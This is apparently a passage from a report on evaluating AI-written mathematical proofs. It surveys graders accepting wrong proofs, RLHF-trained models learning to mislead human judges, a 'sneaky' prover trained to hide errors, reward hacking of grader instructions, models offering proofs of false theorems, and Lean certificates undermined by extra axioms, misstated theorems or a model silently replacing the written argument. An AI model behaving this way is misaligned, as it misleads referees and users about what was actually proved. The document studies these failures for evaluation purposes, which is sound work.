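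The 50 technically correct solutions interpreted the problem in a way Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. This usually happened because Aletheia had not received the definitions that Bloom's site uses. A grader who checks only whether each step follows will accept such a solution. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, therefore gave their proof-writing system a separate check for whether the proof uses the intended reading of the problem or one that makes it trivial.

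Feng and colleagues described five of the 13 meaningful solutions as seemingly new, while the other eight matched results already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four problems autonomously. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the system found some of the 13 solutions in the literature and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open.

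The human verdicts are uncertain too. Most of the first readers were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly. They narrowed the pool to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. At least 36 of the 63 technically correct solutions therefore seem to have had only the quick reading, which could have missed errors.

Feng and colleagues followed Terence Tao's advice to emphasise their failures. They point out that reports of AI successes tend to omit the time people spend checking wrong solutions and tracking down subtle errors. A reader can't tell how reliable an unchecked solution is without knowing how many attempts the system made and how often the solutions it selects are wrong.

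In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Suppose, for illustration, that each manuscript came from a different problem and that OpenAI's selection kept every correct one. If 5% of the failures also got through, about 170 of the 722 manuscripts would be wrong. If 1% got through, about 30 would be wrong.

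### Revising a proof until the grader is satisfied

Many proof-writing systems return the grader's objections to the model, which revises the proof and submits it again. Each round removes errors the grader noticed but may leave others. Zhao and colleagues warn that later revisions can improve a proof's presentation while leaving the same gap open.

In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how a system revising its answer to an olympiad problem can settle on a wrong proof whose fatal flaws the grader ignores or treats as minor slips. They call this a cognitive well. Their main example is an earlier system by Huang and Yang, tested on 30 advanced problems. On 28 of them, the system's internal grader gave a solution full marks in five separate readings. Another model grader, which had a reference solution, rated more than half of these solutions completely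 wrong. Human experts gave the system 24% of the marks.

Repeated grading should have prevented this if the grader's mistakes were independent. A grader that misses 10% of errors at random would pass a wrong proof five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases. The grader evidently kept making the same mistake, and the revisions had made the proofs more likely to contain errors it missed.

These errors were not always hard for people to see. When Dang and colleagues ran the earlier system themselves, one solution passed all five readings even though it contained an explicit statement that it was incomplete and that the last step was unproved. Any human referee would have rejected it at once. They attribute the false acceptances to a loophole in the grader's instructions and think they suggest reward hacking, in which a system obtains a reward without doing the intended task.

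Dang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by separating doubtful steps from the surrounding proof. Their system turns each gap into a self-contained conjecture, then has fresh copies of the model try to prove both the conjecture and its negation without seeing the original argument. A proof of the negation is a reason to abandon the approach.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without the conjecture stage it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as much computation on each problem as the full system needed for its hardest one. On one problem, the internal grader gave a completely wrong solution 6 out of 7 points, and the reduced system made no further progress.

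With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6%. Princeton's Momus, which appears to be the same system, then passed only one of ten problems in First Proof's second batch, although technical faults affected several of its runs. So a method that works on olympiad problems may not protect against the errors in research proofs.

### Changing the reward and keeping the task the same

In these cases, wrong solutions got past a grader, but the cases do not show that training makes a model better at producing such solutions. Testing that requires comparing a model's errors on the same problems before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for reading comprehension and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

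In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. Both models had about 7 billion parameters. People then judged the outputs for 250 questions per task. Experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question. Students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

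The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated human judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the programming task, the reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
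|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-acceptance rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

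In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes argued for both answers, while the trained model consistently defended its wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer self-contained parts and more complicated logic, so people found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. One of these programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The judge rejected the untrained model's program for the same problem, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

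Wen and colleagues also trained the models with an exact reward for correctness. On 160 of the questions, correctness increased and human approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. Because the starting models and tasks were the same, this is strong evidence that the approval-based rewards caused most of the earlier rise in false acceptance.

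The study is weaker evidence about mathematics. A reader with three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has to trust much of the argument. A mathematical referee may spend hours on a proof and can check each step without relying on the author's account of a source. But a research proof can be much harder to follow than a short program. The models were also small by current standards, and the study did not vary the judges' expertise.

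### Experiments with school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most relevant training experiments in mathematics, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers.

In their first experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. The model became much more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and their judgements became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially for problems that the model could not solve reliably.

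An exact reward can therefore make solutions harder to check even though it doesn't reward persuasive writing. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that exact rewards raised false acceptance only slightly, because the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues measured also falls when people reject correct solutions. People might reject a correct proof because they can't follow it, so an unreadable proof may waste a referee's time without misleading the referee into accepting a mistake.

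Their main method is meant to keep solutions easy to check. They train a small verifier to predict which solutions are correct, then train a larger model in two roles. The model is rewarded most in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. They then train the verifier on examples from both roles and repeat the cycle.

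In early rounds, the sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a localised flaw such as a wrong translation of the problem's wording into an equation. People also became less accurate at judging them, but Kirchner and colleagues describe this part of the human test as a potentially flawed pilot. The model was told to be wrong and rewarded for it, so the result shows that a model can learn to hide errors, not that ordinary training teaches it to do so.

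Another test comes closer to optimisation for plausibility, because the reward was the verifier's score whether or not the answer was right. The researchers counted this as a successful attack on the verifier if the model's accuracy fell below 20% while it learned to score well with the verifier. Attacks succeeded until the fourth round of the cycle against verifiers with a thousandth of the model's training compute. When the verifier had a hundredth, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

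So rewarding a model for convincing a much weaker grader can make the model worse at mathematics, at least on school problems. However, the tested model was in the sneaky role, which may have made wrong solutions more likely from the start. The thousandfold gap between the model and the grader may also be larger than the gap between a leading model and its developers' graders.

The method produced helpful solutions that were right less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The helpful solutions were still right more often than the starting model's, and people could judge them just as well. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this loss and uses the earlier game as its baseline. The sneaky model in that baseline is still explicitly told to make a wrong solution look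 convincing, so this paper also tests deception on request.

### Proofs of false statements

A model that has learned to produce acceptable proofs may offer one even when no proof exists. BrokenMath, a benchmark that Petrov and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this by altering true theorems to make them false, so any claimed proof of an altered theorem is wrong. According to Koren, the best model tested still offered proofs for about 29% of the false statements. Countermeasures reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

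Training may contribute to this. If every problem in a training set has a proof, a model never earns a reward for objecting that the statement is false. But a model that only imitates textbooks could behave the same way, since the statements textbooks ask students to prove are nearly always true. The 29% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and it describes models from 2025. It also doesn't measure how convincing the proofs were, so a reader might have caught the error in every one.

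### Graders that are harder to exploit

Developers can improve the grader along with the model, though the argument so far assumes that the grader stays the same. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, each new verifier trained on wrong solutions that had fooled earlier ones, and later attacks needed more training steps to find a weakness. Over the same rounds, the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge. Training against a grader can therefore make solutions more correct and easier to check, as long as someone keeps correcting the grader with known answers.

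A stricter grader can also help. Dang and colleagues compared their grader with ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built, on 1,000 olympiad solutions with human grades. They counted a score of 6 or 7 out of 7 as acceptance.

| Grader | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Scores in the same category as the human grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader, no reference solution | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
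| ProofAutoGrader, with reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The strict grader agrees with people less often but accepts far fewer wrong solutions. This is useful in a proof-writing system, because the system tries again if the grader rejects a correct proof but stops searching if it accepts a wrong one. When Dang and colleagues tried a milder version of their grader, it agreed better with human grades but made the whole system perform worse.

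On very hard problems, even the strict grader can accept mostly wrong solutions. If 95% of attempts are wrong, about 82% of those it accepts after a single reading will be wrong. If a solution had to pass three readings and the grader's mistakes were independent, the share would fall to about 19%. But assuming independence can be unsafe, as Huang and Yang's system showed when it failed after five perfect readings.

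DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical proofs, relies on a trained grader whose verdicts its developers also check. According to Dang and colleagues, it grades every answer 64 times and scored 61.9% on the 30 advanced problems, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 per problem. They suspect that it grades each answer so many times because of cognitive wells. The score shows that a system built around a model grader can solve hard problems, but it doesn't measure how many of the system's failures would convince a human reader.

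Koren tried a less resource-intensive safeguard in economic theory, in which one developer's model proposed results and another developer's model tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including a result on budget balance that Koren thinks a single confident pass would have let through.

Exact checks remove the incentive to persuade. Adamczewski and Bloom's test accepted only machine-checked proofs, so a proof with a false step received no reward, however convincing it seemed. But grading with an answer key still gives full reward to a bad argument that reaches the right number.

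### Rewards for admitting failure

Developers can also reward a model for stating that it has no proof. Similarly, in First Proof's third batch, a blank page scored higher than a wrong proof. How well this works depends on how often the grader detects wrong proofs, because the ones it accepts aren't penalized.

Suppose an accepted proof earns 1 point, a rejected one costs w points, and a blank page earns nothing. If the model's proof has a probability p of being correct and the grader never rejects a correct proof, the expected score for submitting it is

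1 − (1 − p) d (1 + w)

This is above zero when

p > 1 − 1 / (d (1 + w))

If the penalty is 1 point and the grader catches every error, a model should submit only proofs that are more than 50% likely to be correct. If the grader catches 90% of errors, the threshold falls to 44%. If it catches half, the threshold is zero, and the model loses nothing on average by submitting every proof. With that grader, the developer would have to raise the penalty to 3 points to restore the 50% threshold.

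Rewarding the model for honestly admitting failure has the same weakness. If wrong proofs carry no penalty, a proof that is certainly wrong still receives an average reward of 1 − d, its chance of being accepted. The model gains by admitting failure only if the reward for doing so is higher than that. With d = 0.90, a reward slightly above 0.1 is enough. With d = 0.50, the reward has to exceed 0.5, and the model would then also gain by giving up on some problems it had a chance of solving.

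The model also has to recognise its weak proofs. Aletheia's checks held back 488 responses, but 137 of the 200 graded solutions they let through were wrong, so the checks were unreliable on these problems. A model can instead claim less. When the system by Zhao and colleagues can't prove the full statement, it records the strongest partial result it has proved and marks the rest as open. A referee then has a smaller claim to check and can see where the gap is.

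### Which links have been tested in mathematics?

The evidence from mathematics is strongest for selection and weakest for the claim that training makes errors harder for experts to find.

| Claim | Evidence from mathematics | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection can leave mostly wrong solutions | Research problems: 68.5% of Aletheia's graded solutions were wrong | Not needed, since the arithmetic is general |
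| Revision can produce wrong proofs that the system's grader accepts | Olympiad problems, where most of the 28 solutions that got full marks from one system's grader were wrong | None considered here |
| Training for a grader's approval can reward wrong solutions at the expense of accuracy | School problems, with a much weaker grader | Reading and programming, where approval rose but correctness barely did |
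| Such training makes errors harder for people to find | School problems only, in a flawed pilot with a model told to be wrong | Reading and programming, where false acceptance rose by 18 to 24 points |
| It makes leading models' errors harder for expert referees to find | No direct test among these studies | No direct test among these studies |

The results on reading and programming probably carry over partly to mathematics, because mathematical referees also rely on clear structure and familiar warning signs, but the size of the effect may be quite different. An expert who checks every step could resist most of the persuasion that worked on readers who had only three minutes, but would still have trouble finding an error in a cited theorem or a long calculation.

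Removing obvious errors, imitating human papers and choosing among several drafts can each leave mistakes that are harder to find, just as rewarding a model for approval can.

To tell these apart, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same proof problems. A model grader would reward both copies, but experts would regularly correct the grader used for the second. Mathematicians would then look for errors in the proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. Some proofs would contain planted errors to measure how closely the mathematicians read. If they caught a smaller share of the first copy's errors on problems that both copies got wrong, the reward from the uncorrected grader would be the likely cause.

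## What mistakes can remain once a proof has been checked by machine?

Lean's core is a small program called the kernel. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from definitions, earlier results and axioms (statements assumed without proof). If the kernel works correctly, the formal statement of an accepted proof follows from those axioms, however long or unreadable the proof is.

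The kernel therefore catches every invalid step in the formal proof. But a mistake can also lie somewhere that the kernel doesn't examine.

| Possible mistake | How someone can find it |
|---|---|
| A step in the formal proof does not follow | The kernel rejects the proof |
| The formal proof uses an extra axiom or leaves a gap | A script can list every axiom that the proof depends on |
| The formal statement differs from the intended theorem | A reader has to compare the two, including the definitions |
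| The printed proof differs from the formal one | A reader has to compare them step by step |

### How a Lean certificate can be worthless

In February 2026, Tao wrote that a Lean formalisation can give extremely high confidence in a proof if people use it correctly. But he warned that a certificate may be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system produced it without supervision from a Lean expert. He listed extra axioms, malicious metaprogramming and subtle errors in the formal statement as possible problems.

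Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, one of which allows picking an element from any non-empty collection. Someone who adds a false axiom, such as 0 = 1, can prove anything. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. Both problems are easy to find because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the placeholder appears in that list.

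Lean allows metaprogramming, which means writing code that produces or changes other code. Mathematicians use it to define new notation, among other things, but a malicious file could use it to make a line that looks like the intended theorem mean something else.

One safeguard is to settle the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026), a developer's post about Lean projects, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking each finished proof against them with two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator. The post warns that many people now formalising mathematics with AI are new to Lean and may trust a proof as soon as it compiles. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems uses a similar procedure, in which reviewers check each problem statement and Comparator checks the solutions. Comparing the proof with a fixed statement stops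 a system from proving an easier theorem unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the original formal statement was wrong.

### A small change that makes a conjecture trivial

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, from 1948, states that for every whole number n ≥ 2 there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 5, one solution to the Erdős–Straus equation is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Nobody had found a general proof in the decades after Erdős and Straus proposed the conjecture.

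In Lean, dividing one natural number by another gives a natural number, rounded down. Someone who declares n, x, y and z as natural numbers and copies the formula unchanged has therefore written a different statement. For any n ≥ 5, the left side rounds down to 0, and so does each term on the right if x, y and z are all 2, so the equation holds. The three remaining cases are also easy. With x = 1 and y = z = 2, both sides equal 1 for n = 3 and n = 4. With x = y = 1 and z = 2, both sides equal 2 for n = 2.

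The proof takes a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept it. To state the real conjecture, the author has to tell Lean to treat the numbers as fractions. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean's division rule could read the formula and see nothing wrong.

A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the result it accompanies. *From Solvers to Research* describes a sequence of results in probability theory in which the Lean formalisation covered only a special case. A later proof in ordinary language established the stronger statement.

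Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that a reader can trust a formal proof after inspecting only the problem statement, the definitions and the axioms, without reading the proof itself. They ran a contest on ten research-level problems in number theory and received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. If a Lean proof compiled but its definitions did not match the problem, they put it in the same category as code that did not compile.

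The contest's results suggest that models are too lenient when they inspect code, a job evaluators may want to give them because there is so much to read. Three models judged the code that accompanied the proofs, some of it in Lean and some in computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas without checking a proof from the axioms. Their verdicts matched the human verdicts in 54.2% of cases, no better than always giving the most common one. In 23.6% of cases, the models accepted code that the human reviewers had judged incomplete or seriously flawed. This share fell to 11.7% when the models also received summaries of the proof and the code and a list of conflicts between the two. The figures combine both kinds of code, so they don't show how often a model would miss a misstated theorem in Lean.

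### OpenAI's ten results

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

The formal proofs pass the tests that a script can run. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs in the repository contained `sorry`. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a company blog, the main files declare no axioms of their own, and the release includes material for rechecking the proofs with Comparator.

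These tests can't show whether each formal statement matches the intended conjecture. The repository labels the formalisations "agent-reviewed", which suggests that models did at least some of the comparison.

The printed text can contain mistakes even if the formal statements are right. A later note reported that one lemma in the 249-page manuscript had its condition reversed. If the Lean version had the same reversal, any step that relied on the lemma would probably have failed to compile, so the mistake most likely exists only in print. It doesn't affect the theorem, but a mathematician who uses the printed lemma elsewhere could reach a false conclusion.

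### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, found by an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness".

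In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of OpenAI's 166-page manuscript with the Lean code and found that the two give different proofs. They accept that the code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the manuscript is wrong, but they argue that the code cannot show that the manuscript is right.

They illustrate the problem with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the wrong proof appeared to have been verified in Lean.

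The usual procedure encourages such substitutions. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, but the kernel doesn't check whether the code follows the written proof. If a step in that proof is false, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Like a correct final answer, the accepted code then confirms the conclusion but not the written argument.

The first mismatch in OpenAI's manuscript concerns a lemma about functions on a two-dimensional torus, a flat square whose opposite edges are joined. For a function F on the torus, N⁻¹F is the function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m.

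- In the manuscript, the bound depends on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4.
- In the Lean code, the bound depends on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The Lean version is weaker because it assumes that F has one more derivative. The two proofs differ in how they bound an infinite series. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)^(m + 4). Finding N⁻¹F removes at most one power from the denominator, and taking m derivatives removes another m, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power where a third would have been enough, so it needs the extra derivative.

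The manuscript's stronger bound thus appears to be correct, and in this case the mismatch reveals no error in either version. But Lean never checked the bound as printed.

The second mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure, used to show that two solutions of the equations are the same. The printed bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The manuscript's proof cites a published theorem about certain operators, whereas the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators. The model may have avoided the theorem because a complete formal proof would have had to include a proof of it.

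Bastounis and colleagues present two discrepancies that they checked in detail, and they think there are probably more. They did not compare every lemma, so their study does not show how often mismatches occur. GPT-6 Astra found each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, but the researchers had told it which passage worried them. Confirming the discrepancies by hand was slow and delicate.

They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and that the task is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show how often models mistranslate ordinary papers.

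According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. But if there are two proofs, the kernel has checked only one, and the other still needs referees. The newspaper also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

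One way to reduce the differences between a written proof and its machine-checked version is to give them the same structure. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes that each definition and lemma in the text should correspond to one named item in the code, and that a step justified "by Lemma L" should use exactly that lemma. A reader can then compare the proofs piece by piece, but still has to decide whether each pair matches.

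### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was much larger, and most of it came without formal proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation.

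Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it discovered the problems during an internal audit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* also credits the company with identifying the error. But a later Infobae report, citing Scientific American, attributes the discovery to unnamed experts. OpenAI's account is more specific, but it comes from the company itself.

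It is also unclear whether the three manuscripts had Lean proofs, but they probably did not, at least for their main claims. If Lean had confirmed the intended theorem, OpenAI could have kept the result and rewritten the argument from the formal proof. Withdrawal makes more sense if the company no longer had a valid proof of any kind.

Infobae later reported that about 42% of the main results in the repository have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a formal proof and 216 do not. A manuscript containing a secondary result may have no formalisation even if the main result in its family has one.

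The unformalised results may be less reliable than the collection as a whole. Suppose that 20% of the 372 main results are wrong, that OpenAI tried to formalise all of them, and that every formalisation it completed states the intended theorem. All of the roughly 74 wrong results would then be among the 216 without a formal proof, so about a third of those would be wrong. If OpenAI did not try to formalise many of the results, for instance because it ran out of time, the difference would be smaller.

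Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

### Why 17 in 722 is not an error rate

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that percentage includes both minor problems, such as an obsolete citation, and the sign error, which invalidated a proof. One mistake is also counted three times, because two manuscripts depended on the one that contained it.

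More importantly, nobody could have examined all 722 manuscripts closely in a day. The number of faults found depends on how many manuscripts people or programs had checked by then and how many of their faults they caught. The next table shows how many manuscripts would be faulty under three assumptions, if all 17 are faulty and the checked manuscripts are typical.

| Share of manuscripts checked | Share of faulty ones caught | Implied number of faulty manuscripts | Share of the release |
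|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 19 | 3% |
| 25% | 50% | 136 | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 340 | 47% |

OpenAI hasn't published the numbers needed to choose between these cases. If the company found the faults in an audit, the result depends on how many manuscripts it audited. If outside experts found them, it depends on which manuscripts had attracted readers, probably those with the most striking claims.

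Dividing the 17 by the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted would give 0.4%, which is even less informative. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the attempts the company left out, so any errors in them could not have been among the 17. The number of attempts still matters because it shows how much selection took place.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the 722 manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Selecting for significance can raise the share of wrong proofs even when nobody chooses badly, because an argument with a hidden mistake can reach a stronger conclusion than is true. Suppose the model produced 1,000 convincing proofs, 100 of them wrong. If 20% of the correct proofs and 40% of the wrong ones look significant, the company would select 180 correct proofs and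 40 wrong ones, raising the share of wrong proofs from 10% to 18%.

Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. With that list, outsiders could at least calculate how often the model produces a claimed solution, and mathematicians could check whether the manuscripts it completed differ from the ones it abandoned.

People may find more errors as they read the manuscripts. Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company would keep adding formalisations and any corrections it finds. Each correction appears as a new version, and earlier ones stay public. Infobae's later report still gives the number of withdrawn manuscripts as three. That is weak evidence that the rest are sound, since the mathematicians it quotes expect that understanding the whole collection could take months or years.

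### Formalisation as an audit

Formalisation could also help measure how many errors readers miss. An evaluator would translate proofs that experts had accepted into Lean, step by step, and count how many contain a false statement or a step that nobody can justify without changing the theorem. In principle, this would reveal errors that a second human reading might also miss.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports a small audit of this kind. It presents a tool that helps authors find and repair gaps in their papers, which its developers tried on three papers of their own. Revisions were needed for 5 of 7 results in the first paper, 15 of 29 in the second, and none of 12 in the third. In total, 20 of 48 results (42%) needed revision, in papers that the developers presumably believed to be correct.

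The paper with five faulty results estimates the effect of a treatment in extreme conditions. Its central formula requires that the people who received the treatment be comparable to those who didn't, even after accounting for an unobserved source of noise. The paper's stated assumptions do not guarantee this. The tool's reviewer, a language model, constructed an example that satisfies the assumptions but in which the formula gives 3/2 when the true effect is 3/4. The authors kept the formula and added the missing conditions.

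Three other results inherited this error, and some of their proofs had other errors too. One of these results stated that an estimate becomes accurate at a certain rate as the sample grows. In the reviewer's counterexample, the probability that the stated bound holds tends to zero. After the repairs, Lean accepted proofs of all seven results, though several of the results were weaker than in the paper.

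These numbers aren't an error rate for mathematics in general. The developers chose their own papers, which mostly concern applied fields with many technical assumptions. A result also counts as needing revision if it lacks a condition that every reader would have taken for granted, so the 42% includes minor mistakes. All the papers were written by people, and mistakes may be more or less common in proofs written by models.

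The language model found most of the errors while reviewing the paper in ordinary mathematical language, before the tool had written any Lean code. Four further questions arose while the tool was writing the formal statements, all about points the paper had left open. Lean mainly served to confirm that the repaired results hold. An evaluator could get some of the same benefit from a careful model reviewer alone, but would then have no comparable check on the repairs.

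An audit that uses Lean must also account for proofs that a model silently repairs and proofs that it fails to formalise. Suppose experts have accepted 100 proofs, 20 of which contain a fatal error, and the model tries to formalise them all.

| | 80 sound proofs | 20 wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a Lean proof | 60 | 12, by replacing the faulty argument |
| The model gives up | 20 | 8 |

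An evaluator who treats all 72 completed proofs as sound and finds counterexamples for 3 of the other 28 would report an error rate of 3%. One who treats every unfinished proof as wrong would report 28%. The true rate is 20%, and neither evaluator would detect the 12 wrong proofs that the model repaired along the way.

The evaluator can reduce the first problem by requiring the model to follow the printed proof lemma by lemma and record every departure. Someone then has to decide whether each departure was for convenience, like the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes code, or because the printed step was false. The model's ability to repair a proof helps an author who wants a correct theorem, but it makes an audit less accurate.

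The second problem is worse if the evaluator formalises only what is easy to formalise. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, covers some fields much better than others, and a model working in a poorly covered field has to write the definitions first. Proofs that spell out every step are also easier to formalise than proofs that rely on pictures or "standard arguments", where referees have often found the crucial gap. A sample of easily formalised proofs would therefore probably contain fewer errors than the proofs that readers accept in general.

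OpenAI's release may show this unevenness. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. If 42% of the manuscripts in every field had one, a random group of seven would include at most one with a Lean proof about 13% of the time, so the low number could easily be due to chance. To avoid the bias, an evaluator has to choose the proofs at random before anyone knows which can be formalised, and report unfinished formalisations separately.

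Even a complete formalisation may leave cited theorems unproved. *PaperFormalizer* usually adds such theorems to the Lean code as explicit assumptions, because proving them would take too long. If a paper misquotes a theorem, Lean's kernel will accept every step that follows from the misquotation. The tool therefore compares each cited result with its source in a separate step. An audit of model-written research proofs would need the same check, since misused sources caused many of the failures in First Proof's second batch.

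## How can an evaluator estimate the mistakes that nobody found?

A formal proof can settle whether a theorem holds, but an evaluator who compares two models usually has only written proofs and the verdicts of the people or models that read them. The evaluator then has to use the errors those readers found to estimate how many they missed. Doctors, ecologists and software engineers have the same problem because they can rarely count every infection, animal or bug. Their methods also work for proofs, but most can fail when some errors are much harder to find than others.

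### A comparison in which only the model changes

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare an older model with a newer one. Each model attempts the same problems once, without human help. The evaluator counts every attempt, including any that a system would normally withhold. The problems include a few false statements, so that the evaluator can measure how often each model offers a proof of something untrue.

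The problems should be new to both models, and the evaluator shouldn't choose them by testing the older one. First Proof screened its second-batch problems on current models. In a comparison, that kind of screening would leave only problems the older model had failed, which would favour the newer model even if the two were equally good.

Referees should not know which model wrote a proof. Even if the evaluator hides the names, as First Proof did, a referee who has read many proofs may recognise a model by its style. Putting all the proofs in the same layout makes this less likely. Rewriting them would hide the style better, but it could also add or repair errors.

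Each referee should know the field, have the same amount of time for each proof and grade the same number of proofs from each model. A referee who has just read one proof of a theorem will find a second proof of it easier to check, so half the referees should read the older model's proof first and the other half the newer model's.

Graders also have to be equally strict, because a grader can catch more errors by rejecting more proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* therefore compares graders at a fixed false-rejection rate, the share of valid proofs they reject. With that rate limited to 5% on a test based on First Proof, the model gpt-oss-120b caught 36% of the invalid solutions by repeated voting and 58% by first proposing specific errors and then checking each one. The proofs of both models being compared therefore need the same grading method.

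Proof length is harder to handle. If the newer model writes twice as much, a referee with two hours has half as much time for each page. The evaluator can set a page limit or compare only pairs of proofs with similar lengths. Suppose that across all the proofs, referees catch 80% of the older model's wrong proofs and 60% of the newer model's. Among pairs of similar length, they catch 80% of the older model's and 75% of the newer model's. Length would then seem to explain most of the difference, unless the matched pairs came from easier problems. The evaluator should report both results, since users have to read the proofs at the length the model writes them.

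### Auditing the proofs that passed

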